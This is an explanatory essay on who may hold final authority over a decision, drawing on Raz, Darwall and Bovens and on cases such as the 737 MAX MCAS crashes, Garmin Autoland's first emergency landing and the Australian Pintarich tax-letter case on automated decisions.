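# Who may have the final say: accountability, explanation and owning a decision

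## What final authority over a decision is, and what it is said to require

Final authority over a decision is the power to make it take effect without anyone else's approval. Judges hold it over verdicts and ministers over permits, but fairly junior officials also hold it over visas, licences and welfare payments. Political philosophers have long asked what entitles a person to such power, and scholars of law and public administration have their own versions of the question. Nearly all of them had human beings and human institutions in mind. Computer systems now score, rank and recommend in many of the same settings, and some issue decisions with no person in between. The old question therefore now extends to what a decider must be able to do and whether an AI system could do it.

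The literature is divided on what gives someone authority over a decision. One view bases authority on results, so those who decide better than we would ourselves have a claim on our obedience. The other holds that deciding well does not in itself give anyone authority, and that the decider must be able to give reasons, stand by them and answer to somebody for the outcome.

### Advising, deciding, carrying out and reviewing

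In an invented case, a warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies for a disability benefit. A computer system at the benefits agency processes his medical file and recommends refusal. An officer reads the recommendation, looks through the file and refuses the claim. A clerk closes the record and posts the letter. The worker appeals, and four months later a tribunal takes up the case.

The system advised the officer, but its recommendation did not change the worker's legal position. If the officer had fallen ill that week, the claim would have stayed open. The officer made the decision, because her refusal ended the pending claim and left the worker with only a right to appeal. The clerk carried out the decision. If he had forgotten to post the letter, he would have made a mistake, but he would not have granted the benefit. The tribunal reviews the refusal and can confirm it, change it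 or send it back. Systems like the agency's are called decision support because they score, rank or recommend while a human formally decides.

The officer's authority is final even though the tribunal can overturn her decisions, because her refusal takes effect on the day she makes it and stands until someone successfully challenges it. An officer whose refusals take effect only when a supervisor signs them lacks final authority. The difference is whether the other person is involved before or after the decision takes effect.

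### Power, authority and legitimacy

A person can have power over someone's affairs without having authority over them. An employee with access to the agency's database could delete the worker's claim out of spite, and the worker would not be paid. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, gives the example of someone who gets you to eat bean sprouts through blackmail, a bribe or a talk about their health benefits. That person has influenced you but has not exercised authority over you. Exercising authority changes what people have reason to do, but so does asking for help with the groceries. The difference is that someone who makes a request expects you to weigh it along with your other reasons, while someone who gives an order means it to replace them.

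Philosophers call a reason that replaces other reasons pre-emptive. Hershovitz notes that the legal doctrine of *res judicata* has the same structure. Once a court issues a binding judgment, the judgment replaces the original cause of action, which nobody can rely on again. The refusal in the benefit case has a similar effect inside the agency, where the clerk is not supposed to reweigh the worker's pain against the agency's budget before he posts the letter.

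Whether anyone has the right to issue such decisions is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes de facto authority from legitimate authority. A body has de facto authority when people generally obey it because enough of them believe it has the right to command, and legitimate authority when it actually has that right. Theorists in the tradition of Max Weber, however, often call authority "legitimate" when people merely accept it. A statute does not by itself make authority legitimate. Darwall (2007) points out in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* that those who make and enforce the law claim genuine authority for it, and they may be wrong.

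Accounts also differ on what the right includes. In the weakest version, it is a liberty to issue directives and enforce them. A stronger version adds the power to impose duties on people. The strongest adds that people owe their obedience to the authority, which may demand it of them. The two best-known accounts disagree largely about whether that last element belongs in the definition.

### Raz: authority as a service

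The legal philosopher Joseph Raz studied what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", as he puts it in *The Problem of Authority*. His answer is the service conception. One person has authority over another when the second would probably conform better to the reasons that already apply to him by treating the first person's directives as binding than by deciding for himself. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.

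Hershovitz illustrates this view with patients. Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine. He will do better by following Eboo, a doctor, so Eboo has authority over which drug he takes. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor himself, so his mother has no such authority when she recommends folk remedies. Eboo might still have authority over Dave, even if Dave knows slightly more, because Dave's feelings about his own illness may bias him. Authority on this view depends on who is being directed and on what subject, and Raz accepted that states therefore claim more authority than they have. A body can also have authority without knowing more than the people it directs, as when it serves drivers by getting them all onto the same side of the road.

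Raz added several limits. Authorities should base their directives on the reasons that already apply to the people they direct. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) interprets this to mean that an authority must itself try to assess and weigh those reasons. Authority also doesn't extend to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a team of government psychologists might choose better friends for Alf than he would, but they would still lack the authority to choose them. Raz also wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this requirement and that Raz has to choose between them. If the requirement holds, even a highly accurate decider has no authority over subjects who could never find out how accurate it is.

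The benefit case fits this account indirectly, since a refusal does not tell the worker to do anything. But he and everyone else arguably have reasons to support a fair system of disability payments, and an office that assesses claims more accurately than claimants would assess their own helps them act on those reasons. This argument does not depend on the officer being human. If only good results mattered, there would be a stronger case for giving her job to a more accurate program.

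### Darwall: the standing to demand

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, thinks that Raz's thesis fits good advice as well as it fits authority. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes his counterexample. Suppose that Darwall would save more sensibly for retirement if he treated a financial expert's instructions as binding. Ignoring her would be imprudent, but it would not wrong her, and she has no standing to insist. She therefore has no authority over him, even though Raz's condition is met. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that the advantages of treating someone as an authority are the wrong kind of reason for thinking that she is one.

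The expert's client does not have to answer to her for following her advice. On Darwall's definition, someone has authority over another when the other must answer to them for complying. He illustrates this with a person standing on your foot. You can let him see that you are in pain and hope for sympathy, or you can demand that he move. Only the demand presupposes that you have the standing to make it and gives you grounds for complaint if he stays put. So accountability runs primarily from the subject to the authority, the reverse of how the word is used in public administration.

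People with authority are also accountable, less directly, to those under it. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups, rather than merely threatening him, has to suppose that the private can recognise her authority for himself and hold himself to it. Darwall concludes that anyone with legitimate authority must be able to justify it to the people under it, as equals who can make claims of their own. Both sides therefore need the capacity for mutual accountability. An arrangement that gave the benefit officer the last word and left the worker no way to question it would be hard to justify to him as an equal, though it doesn't follow that she must personally face a tribunal.

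Raz agreed that the financial expert has no authority but denied that her case refutes his account. On McBride's reconstruction, once she has told her client which fund to choose and he believes her, he knows as much on that point as she does and gains nothing further by deferring. Raz also held that a duty to obey need not be owed to the authority, so her lack of standing to complain would prove little. But Andy also knows which drug to take once Eboo has told him, so it is not obvious why the doctor keeps an authority that the financial expert never had. Raz later said that expertise matters to practical authority only in combination with other needs, such as coordination or the fixing of vague boundaries.

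A case from the philosopher Thomas Christiano is harder to reconcile with Raz's normal justification thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will be bad at it. He slows production most by following their orders, so under the thesis the Nazis have authority over him, which few people will accept. Nathan Adams has proposed that an authority must also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with its power over what others have reason to do. This concedes a good deal to Raz's critics, because legitimacy then depends on what the decider is like as well as on how well people do by following it.

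Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, takes a position between the two. She begins from David Estlund's challenge to the expert, "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" She argues that expertise can be enough for legitimacy where it is genuine and where the directive triggers a reason that people already had, much as a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing triggers a driver's reason to stop. In politics, however, expertise tends not to be enough, because on issues such as abortion, climate change and social services the facts are hard to establish and reasonable people disagree about what should be done. Legitimacy then has to come from decisions and procedures that people hold one another to. Her division suits the benefit case well. Experts can judge the scan and the prognosis, but somebody still has to decide how much pain a person must put up with before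 the public supports him, and that is not a matter for experts.

### Accountability as a relation

A standard definition of accountability for institutions comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he thinks the word has come to mean almost anything good about government, and he narrows it to a relation between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body entitled to call the actor to account. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, and after a failure this usually includes explaining and justifying it. The forum can then question the actor about the facts or about whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum may pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

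Bovens holds that accountability requires possible consequences, even if the forum never imposes them, because without them the actor is merely supplying information. Some scholars disagree and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to formally punish anyone. He also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the whole pattern in Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that bound the English king. Four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to him and claim immediate redress, backed by the group's armed force.

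Under Bovens's definition, a tribunal's review of a benefits refusal counts as accountability, because the tribunal can ask for reasons and replace the refusal with a grant. Publishing the agency's refusal rates would make it more transparent but would not count, because no particular forum need examine the figures. Consulting disabled people's organisations in advance would not count either, since actors give account after the fact. When the tribunal replaces a refusal, the consequence falls on the decision, and the officer may never hear of it. Bovens's definition covers this kind of consequence as well as fines and ruined careers. Software cannot suffer a ruined career, but a tribunal can amend a program's refusal as easily as a person's.

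### Responsibility, explanation and justification

An official can be accountable in Bovens's sense for something she had little part in, as when a minister resigns over a refusal she never saw. Moral philosophers ask what connection to an act justifies praising or blaming a person for it. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argues for three distinct kinds of responsibility, which earlier theorists had conflated or ignored. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for others.

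Suppose the officer refused the claim because she thinks people with back trouble are shirkers. The refusal is attributable to her because it expresses a settled attitude of hers. She is answerable for it because we can ask what reasons she saw for refusing and find her judgement poor. She is also accountable in Shoemaker's moral sense, because she failed to give the worker the regard she owed him and he may fairly resent it. Shoemaker argues that someone can be responsible in one of these ways and not in another.

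Other philosophers resist dividing responsibility into separate kinds. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply under the same title, defends a single kind. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith bases responsibility on answerability, so that a person is responsible for something when it makes sense to ask her for the reasons that justify it. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, doubts that the competences Shoemaker requires for each form of responsibility are justified well enough to keep the forms separate. We can ask whether the refusal expressed the officer's own judgement, and whether she can defend it, without deciding how many kinds of responsibility there are.

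A demand for reasons is ambiguous because it can be a request for an explanation or for a justification. An explanation is an account of how and why a decision came about, while a justification is an account of why it was right, whether or not those considerations moved anybody. An example from Hershovitz illustrates the difference, though he uses it to distinguish acting for a reason from merely doing what the reason requires. Aaron visits the hospital where his grandmother is a patient, but he goes because he hopes to run into Michelle, whom he has a crush on. His grandmother's illness justifies the visit, but his hope of seeing Michelle explains it.

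The officer's letter might state that the worker can still do seated work, which may be true and a good ground for refusal. But if the officer in fact refused because the system had flagged the file in red and it was nearly five o'clock, the letter justifies the refusal without explaining it. A faithful explanation would mention the flag and the time. Bovens's actor has to "explain and justify", and a forum needs both. A justification helps it judge this refusal, but only a faithful explanation shows what is likely to cause the next one. Someone who cares only about results can worry less about the officer's actual reasons. Raz held that in general people need only do what their reasons require, whatever moves them to do it. Yet his demand that authorities base their directives on the relevant reasons fits badly with an officer who reached the right answer because of a red flag and the time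 of day.

### Six candidate conditions

No single author lists what legitimate final authority requires, but six candidates emerge from these debates:

1. a mandate, i.e., a grant of the power from a source entitled to give it;
2. real power to decide otherwise;
3. a grasp of the case;
4. the ability to give the reasons one acted on;
5. ownership of the value judgements, which means having made them oneself and being ready to stand by them or to admit that they were wrong;
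6. exposure to a forum that can impose consequences.

Few would dispute that final authority requires real power to decide otherwise, because that power distinguishes an officer from a clerk. The disagreement is over how much discretion the officer needs. She still decides when the rules leave her only one lawful answer, but arguably not when her manager disciplines her for every departure from the system's recommendation.

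The requirement that the decision-maker grasp the case also has wide support. Peter imagines a flight attendant who panics in an emergency and yells random instructions that happen to get everyone out efficiently. She argues that the passengers were lucky and that he had no legitimate authority over them. Theories of moral responsibility contain a similar requirement, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats it as a condition on the agent's own cognitive state. There is less agreement about what counts as grasping a case. A follower of Raz might be satisfied if the officer sorts claims reliably, but that would not satisfy someone who wants the officer to understand what a refusal means for a man who cannot lift.

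Lawyers and administrators take the need for a mandate for granted, while philosophers disagree about where one comes from. Consent theorists such as A. John Simmons hold that only the agreement of the governed can provide it. Functionalists argue that some ends, such as security or basic justice, are so urgent that a state may pursue them without everyone's agreement. *A Public Conception of Political Authority* argues that officials must act "in our name" and not merely for us, and that an authority can be tyrannical even with fair procedures and consent. On the service conception, a mandate is hardly a separate condition, because serving people better confers the authority.

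People commonly demand that public officials answer to a forum, and Bovens reports a concern that gaps in accountability undermine the European Union's legitimacy. He defines accountability but does not argue that authority is void without it, and Raz's theory does not require it. Those who do require it disagree about whether reversing the decision is enough or whether the decider must have something to lose.

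The most serious dispute is over whether a decider must be able to give the reasons they acted on, and whether they must own the value judgements behind the decision. Someone who judges authority by results can do without both, provided that a track record or other evidence lets people know that the decider serves them well. Someone persuaded by Darwall or Smith will want a decider whom it makes sense to ask for reasons. Ownership is the more demanding requirement, because the officer could faithfully report that she followed the recommendation even though the judgement about how much pain is too much belonged to whoever set the system's threshold. Owens argues in *What is the problem with authority* that when someone obeys a binding command, responsibility for compliance passes from the subordinate to the superior. That transfer needs a recipient. If the officer treats the recommendation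 as binding, but the system cannot carry the responsibility and its designers never saw the worker's file, the result may be a responsibility gap, meaning a decision for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

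## The aircraft captain: final authority written into law

American aviation law settles in advance who is responsible for a flight. Under section 91.3(a) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the "pilot in command", usually called the captain, is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to", the operation of the aircraft. Giving the power and the responsibility to the same person rules out, at least on paper, the kind of responsibility gap that threatened to open in the benefit case.

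The second paragraph lets the captain depart from any rule in Part 91, the general rules for operating aircraft, as far as needed to deal with an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. If a controller has told a captain to stay at 9,000 feet and smoke starts to fill the cabin, she can descend at once without asking anyone. The smoke would not excuse breaking a rule for an unrelated reason. *Who's the Boss*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, describes this as permission, given in advance, to break the rules, and compares it with the authority of ships' captains in the days of sail.

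Under the third paragraph, a captain who has broken a rule in this way must send a written report to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if the FAA asks for one. This is accountability much as Bovens defines it, and her authority remains final because the report comes after the event. The rule requires her to report the deviation but does not explicitly require reasons. In practice she would need to give them, because the permission covers only what the emergency required, and the FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's licence.

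Pilots can report safety problems to NASA under a separate programme, and another provision in Part 91 bars the FAA from using those reports to punish them unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. Regulators learn more about mistakes this way but give up some of their power to penalise them.

### What the law asks of a captain

A captain needs formal qualifications as well as flying skill. Part 61 of the regulations sets out the licences, medical fitness and recent experience that pilots need. The captain of an aircraft that requires more than one pilot must also meet a separate proficiency requirement. These qualifications are specific to the aircraft and the role. In December 2025 a Cessna Citation II crashed while returning to Statesville, North Carolina, killing all seven people on board. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that only one of them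 was qualified to command it. His son held a private pilot's licence but was not qualified to serve as the second pilot the aircraft required.

However, a captain doesn't have to be able to do everyone else's job. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) give captains full control over the other crew members in flight, whether or not the captains hold the certificates for those members' duties. So the law requires a captain to understand the flight well enough to command it.

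Crew members may not fly within eight hours of drinking alcohol or with an alcohol concentration of 0.04 or more, and the FAA can demand test results when it has reason to suspect a violation. The captain must also judge whether the aircraft is safe to fly and end the flight if it becomes unairworthy.

These duties depend on someone being at the controls. Part 91 almost entirely excludes small drones, whose pilots stay on the ground, and a different part of the regulations covers them. A captain on board sees and feels much of what the aircraft is doing, and if she decides badly, she will usually suffer along with her passengers, whether or not a regulator acts.

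All these requirements concern the pilot. They do little good if the manufacturer and the regulator leave something important out of what pilots learn about the aircraft, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed the nose at a high angle to the oncoming air. MCAS then moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, describes the design. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. Pilots could bring the nose back up with an electric trim switch, but doing so reset MCAS, which could then activate again. Pulling back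 on the control column normally stops an automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer, but it did not do so while MCAS was operating.

On 28 October 2018 an engineer on Bali replaced one of these sensors on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. On that night's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, a warning that the aircraft was about to stall, and the nose kept dropping. An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain used two cut-out switches to stop the stabilizer from moving electrically, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. KNKT found that the crew took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach this solution, during which MCAS activated 12 times. In Jakarta the captain logged three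 instrument warnings but mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switches.

The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. Their instruments disagreed about speed and altitude, and the column shook again. Over more than five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down about twenty times, and the captain kept trimming it back up. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for and read out a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not address the main problem. After the crew reported trouble with the flight controls, the air traffic controller gave them eight heading changes. The pilots neither objected nor declared an emergency.

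The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too briefly to keep up and eventually pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the 75-pound limit in the design rules. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots could not have learned about MCAS from the flight manuals or their training, because neither covered it. Boeing had reasoned that the function was automatic, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures would deal with any fault. The crew also did not know that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an alert for this, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT concluded that pilots should have been told about MCAS, and that the missing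 information made it harder to work out the right response.

The crew had a control that worked, since the cut-out switches had saved the previous flight. But Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. A US congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, Business Jet Traveler reported. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, criticised FAA guidance for letting manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how simultaneous alarms affect pilots.

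The pilots made mistakes too. KNKT found that they coordinated poorly and that the first officer was unfamiliar with the checklist, a weakness his instructors had already noted. The previous crew survived the same fault, which is some evidence that the aircraft could have been saved. But their captain had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before take-off, and they had a third pilot who was free to watch what the aircraft was doing.

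The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, also followed a sensor failure and repeated MCAS activations. It is harder to attribute to ignorance of the software because, as the NTSB pointed out, Boeing had by then told all operators about it. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions to pilots but had not required formal training. The Ethiopian investigators named the MCAS activations as the probable cause, while the NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Both can be true, and the dispute is partly about how much anyone can expect of pilots who have read an instruction but never practised it. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after this crash.

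Section 91.3 did not apply to these flights, but the training manual for the Lion Air crews also gave the captain authority over the flight and responsibility for its safety. On flight 610 that authority was largely nominal. A captain cannot decide whether to leave a system running if he does not know it exists, and a switch is of little use if he cannot work out in time that he needs it. MCAS commands took effect without anyone's approval, so the captain could only undo them afterwards. In this respect he was closer to the tribunal in the benefit case than to the officer, but he had seconds to act, while the tribunal had a file and several months. In those circumstances, a rule that makes the captain responsible can leave the blame with someone who had little control.

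The pilots' ignorance of MCAS would have harmed nobody if the software had worked as intended, so someone who judges authority by results could say the real fault lay in the software. But Boeing was relying on the pilots to correct the software's failures, and they could not reliably correct a system they had never heard of.

### An automatic landing with two pilots awake

Garmin's Autoland can take over an aircraft in an emergency, choose an airport, radio air traffic control and land without human help. It was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 turboprop flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure at about 23,000 feet, and Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

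The pilots were conscious throughout and put on oxygen masks. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reported that they chose to monitor the system and leave it engaged because flying conditions were complex. They therefore decided to let the automatic landing continue, though they had not decided to start it. Unlike the Lion Air crew, they knew which system was flying the aircraft and could have switched it off.

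Accounts differ on who was in command. The system's automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, so anyone listening would have thought that nobody on board could fly. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, treated the pilots as in charge. It thanked them for their "exceptional judgment and execution of protocols" in a statement quoted in Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). The FAA initially confirmed that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that the system had activated, but did not say who was in command, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

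The wording of section 91.3 favours the operator's view. It gives final authority to a pilot and contains no procedure for passing it to equipment. A captain who can take back control and chooses not to is still exercising that authority, much as she would be if she let a first officer land. If both pilots had been unconscious, one of them would still legally have been the captain, but nobody on board could have overruled the system's choice of airport. Few people would object to Autoland landing the aircraft then, since the alternative would be a crash. That result is a strong argument for letting it land when no capable pilot is left, but it does little to settle whether Autoland should be able to override one.

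### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers want to fly large passenger aircraft with fewer pilots at the controls. Their first proposal, which some airlines support, would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A later step could be a single pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether both ideas could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. In June 2025, EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with current cockpits, even for the cruise.

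Several of its concerns are about losing the second person. Nobody would be there to catch a lone pilot's mistakes, to notice that he had fallen asleep or become incapacitated, or to cover for him while he used the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency might be too groggy to help. EASA has not ruled out smaller crews for good. It thinks a "smart cockpit" that monitors the pilot's alertness and reduces the workload might eventually make them possible, but it wants the technology to prove useful first on flights with two pilots. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

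The United States already allows one pilot to fly some small jets, but the FAA has recently become stricter. On 29 September 2026 it ended exemptions that had let people fly older Cessna Citations alone, although the aircraft's certification requires two pilots. Ryan reported that the FAA had found falsified records and improper training. The agency had also found that Citations flown under the exemptions had accidents at about twice the rate of comparable models approved for one pilot.

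The accident figures are weaker evidence than the training failures. The FAA counted accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown, so the gap could partly reflect how much each group flew. The exempted jets were also older designs. Industry groups have asked for the data. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said in October that he was open to alternatives such as extra training and modified aircraft if they achieved an "equivalent level of safety" (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

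Unions want a stricter rule. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a pilots' campaign to keep at least two pilots on every passenger flight. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, who leads the largest US pilots' union, argues that two pilots check each other's work and can take over from each other. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but EASA raised the same two points in its research.

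American and European regulators decide how many pilots an aircraft needs based on safety, which is a matter of results. None of these proposals would remove the last pilot. An aircraft with nobody in command might one day pass the same safety test, but no one would be directly responsible for it under section 91.3, and lawmakers would have to decide whether a good safety record could replace a responsible person.

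## The Australian tax letter: whether a decision needs someone to have made it

American aviation law identifies the person responsible before takeoff. In an Australian tax dispute, the responsible official was just as easy to identify, but he denied having decided anything. The tax office had sent a letter that appeared to excuse a taxpayer from more than 300,000 Australian dollars in interest. The official had produced the letter by typing into a computer template and had not read the result. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether anyone had made the decision that the letter appeared to announce.

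### A letter that nobody had read

Joseph Pintarich had failed to file four years of tax returns on time. In November 2014 he owed about $1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an authorised officer in Hobart. Celantano had the legal power to waive all the interest, but he wrongly believed that he needed a senior officer's approval to waive more than $75,000.

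The two men spoke by phone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to take to his bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

On 8 December the office sent Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included an estimated amount of interest. Celantano had keyed the details into a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds in use, and the system had generated the text. He testified that the sentence about interest should not have been there and he could not explain how it got there.

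Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. When his accountant asked about the interest in February, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the request. The office refused almost all of the request in May 2015 and later told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error. In May 2016 it waived some of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set aside the May 2016 decision. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter in December 2014, and could not use it again.

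### A conclusion and an outward sign of it

All three appeal judges thought Pintarich had read the letter naturally, as an offer to settle both the tax and the interest, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an "objective manifestation" of that conclusion. The letter met the second requirement, but the first was not met because neither Celantano nor anyone else had considered whether Pintarich qualified for a waiver. Celantano had reached a conclusion about giving him time to pay, which the majority treated as a separate matter.

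The test came from *Semunigus*, a 1999 refugee case. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to staff for processing, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. Justice Finn had to decide whether the decision was already final. He held that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then giving it finality by an overt act. Nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, so only the overt act was in dispute. The *Pintarich* majority acknowledged that, but saw no reason not to apply the mental part of Finn's test to interest waivers.

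They accepted that it might not fit every case. In an earlier case, two organisations had asked the Shire of Broome for permission to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. A court held that the shire had refused one application by granting the other, even if nobody had thought about refusing it.

Tax law gives the majority's view some support. The Commissioner or a delegate may waive interest on late payments only if satisfied of certain things, for instance that special circumstances make a waiver fair. It is hard to see how anyone could be satisfied of that without thinking about the circumstances. The majority mentioned this argument but did not rely on it.

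The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unable to rely on official letters. But they said such a mix-up was "unlikely to arise very often" and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect its conclusion. During the hearing, the court also asked whether Pintarich wanted to rely on contract or on estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone going back on a statement that another person has acted on. He did, but all three judges ruled that he had raised these arguments too late. Another taxpayer who raised them in time might still be able to hold the tax office to such a letter without showing that it contained a decision.

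The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that a senator then asked the heads of the tax office how taxpayers could rely on its letters. One of them agreed that the episode did not look good and promised steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr accepted Finn's description as a fair account of how people usually make decisions, but did not think it worked as a test. People sometimes make decisions they did not intend. Courts have a "slip rule" for correcting judges' accidental errors, and an order is still a decision even if it does not say what the judge meant. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a version with the wrong wording and signs it without checking.

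He also thought automation was making Finn's description out of date. Australian departments already used computers for bulk decisions, with people involved only if someone asked for a review. Some statutes explicitly let computer programs make decisions that count as the agency's own. Outside government, automated systems traded shares and made contracts with one another. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when people may have no part in making one.

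Kerr preferred to ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. The December letter passed because Celantano was doing his job, had the necessary authority, and had discussed the request with both Pintarich and his accountant. Nothing about the letter would have alerted Pintarich to a mistake.

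Kerr objected most strongly to letting an agency disown its own letter. If an official could cancel an apparent decision by testifying that he had been thinking something else, Kerr wrote, it would "turn on its head fundamental principles of administrative law". The tax office also stood by the part of the letter that gave Pintarich time to pay but rejected the part about interest. Kerr thought the two were intertwined because both had come out of the same request. He added that the bank might not have lent the money without the letter, although nobody had raised the bank's position and he did not base his conclusion on it. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials came to depend more on computers.

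Australian law sometimes allows an agency to treat a decision with a serious legal flaw as void and make it again. The office could have argued that Celantano had made such a decision in December. Instead, it argued that he had made no decision, which put his state of mind at the centre of the case.

### What each approach protects

The majority's rule has some merit. Nobody could have given reasons for waiving Pintarich's interest, because nobody had any. It is reasonable to expect someone to consider the matter before a public body gives up $300,000. The rule could even help people in Pintarich's position. If the template had wrongly produced a refusal, that would not have been a decision either, and his request would still have been open.

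But he would have had to find out, and a letter's recipient cannot tell whether an official thought about it. Here the evidence came largely from the official himself. An agency that controls such evidence can produce it when a letter turns out to be expensive and otherwise keep quiet. The tax office also benefited from its own carelessness, since Celantano would have found it much harder to deny making a decision if he had read the letter and sent it anyway.

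Judges can use Australia's main federal review statute only where there is a decision to review. In *Addressing Disconnection*, the legal scholar Huggins warns that if a decision needs a human mental process, fully automated decisions on discretionary matters may fall outside the statute. She cites other scholars' warning that this gives agencies a "perverse incentive" to remove people from the process altogether. She also points out that the court expected an official to have thought about the matter, yet no rule required officials to check what their computers produced. The majority left room for exceptions, and its case involved a person who had used a template rather than a system that processed requests by itself, so a later court could avoid the problem, though no one will know whether it would until someone brings a case.

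Kerr's approach deals better with reliance and review, and Huggins prefers it. Its weakness is that a decision can bind people even though nobody has reasons for it. If a faulty system sent out a thousand wrongful refusals, each would take effect and its recipient would have to challenge it. Kerr's reasoning also depends on human involvement more than his remarks about automation suggest. Celantano had been given the case, gathered the facts and meant to send a letter, so Kerr did not have to say what would make an output a decision if no official had been involved.

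The two approaches are easier to combine than the split judgment implies. The law could hold agencies to the letters they send and also require officials to consider a case before sending one.

### Treating a computer's output as an official's decision

Parliament can avoid the argument about mental processes by passing a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's output as the decision of a particular official. Huggins reports a 2017 count of 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that authorise computers to decide on an official's behalf. The provisions cover matters such as social security, migration and veterans' benefits.

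The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) explains that a system that makes decisions under a statute needs express legal authority, and that the statute must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has "ultimate responsibility". This is usually a minister or the head of an agency. The guidance also allows the statute to nominate the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity, even though an agency is not a natural person. Albania has named a piece of software as a minister, whereas a deeming provision leaves the office with the person or institution that holds it.

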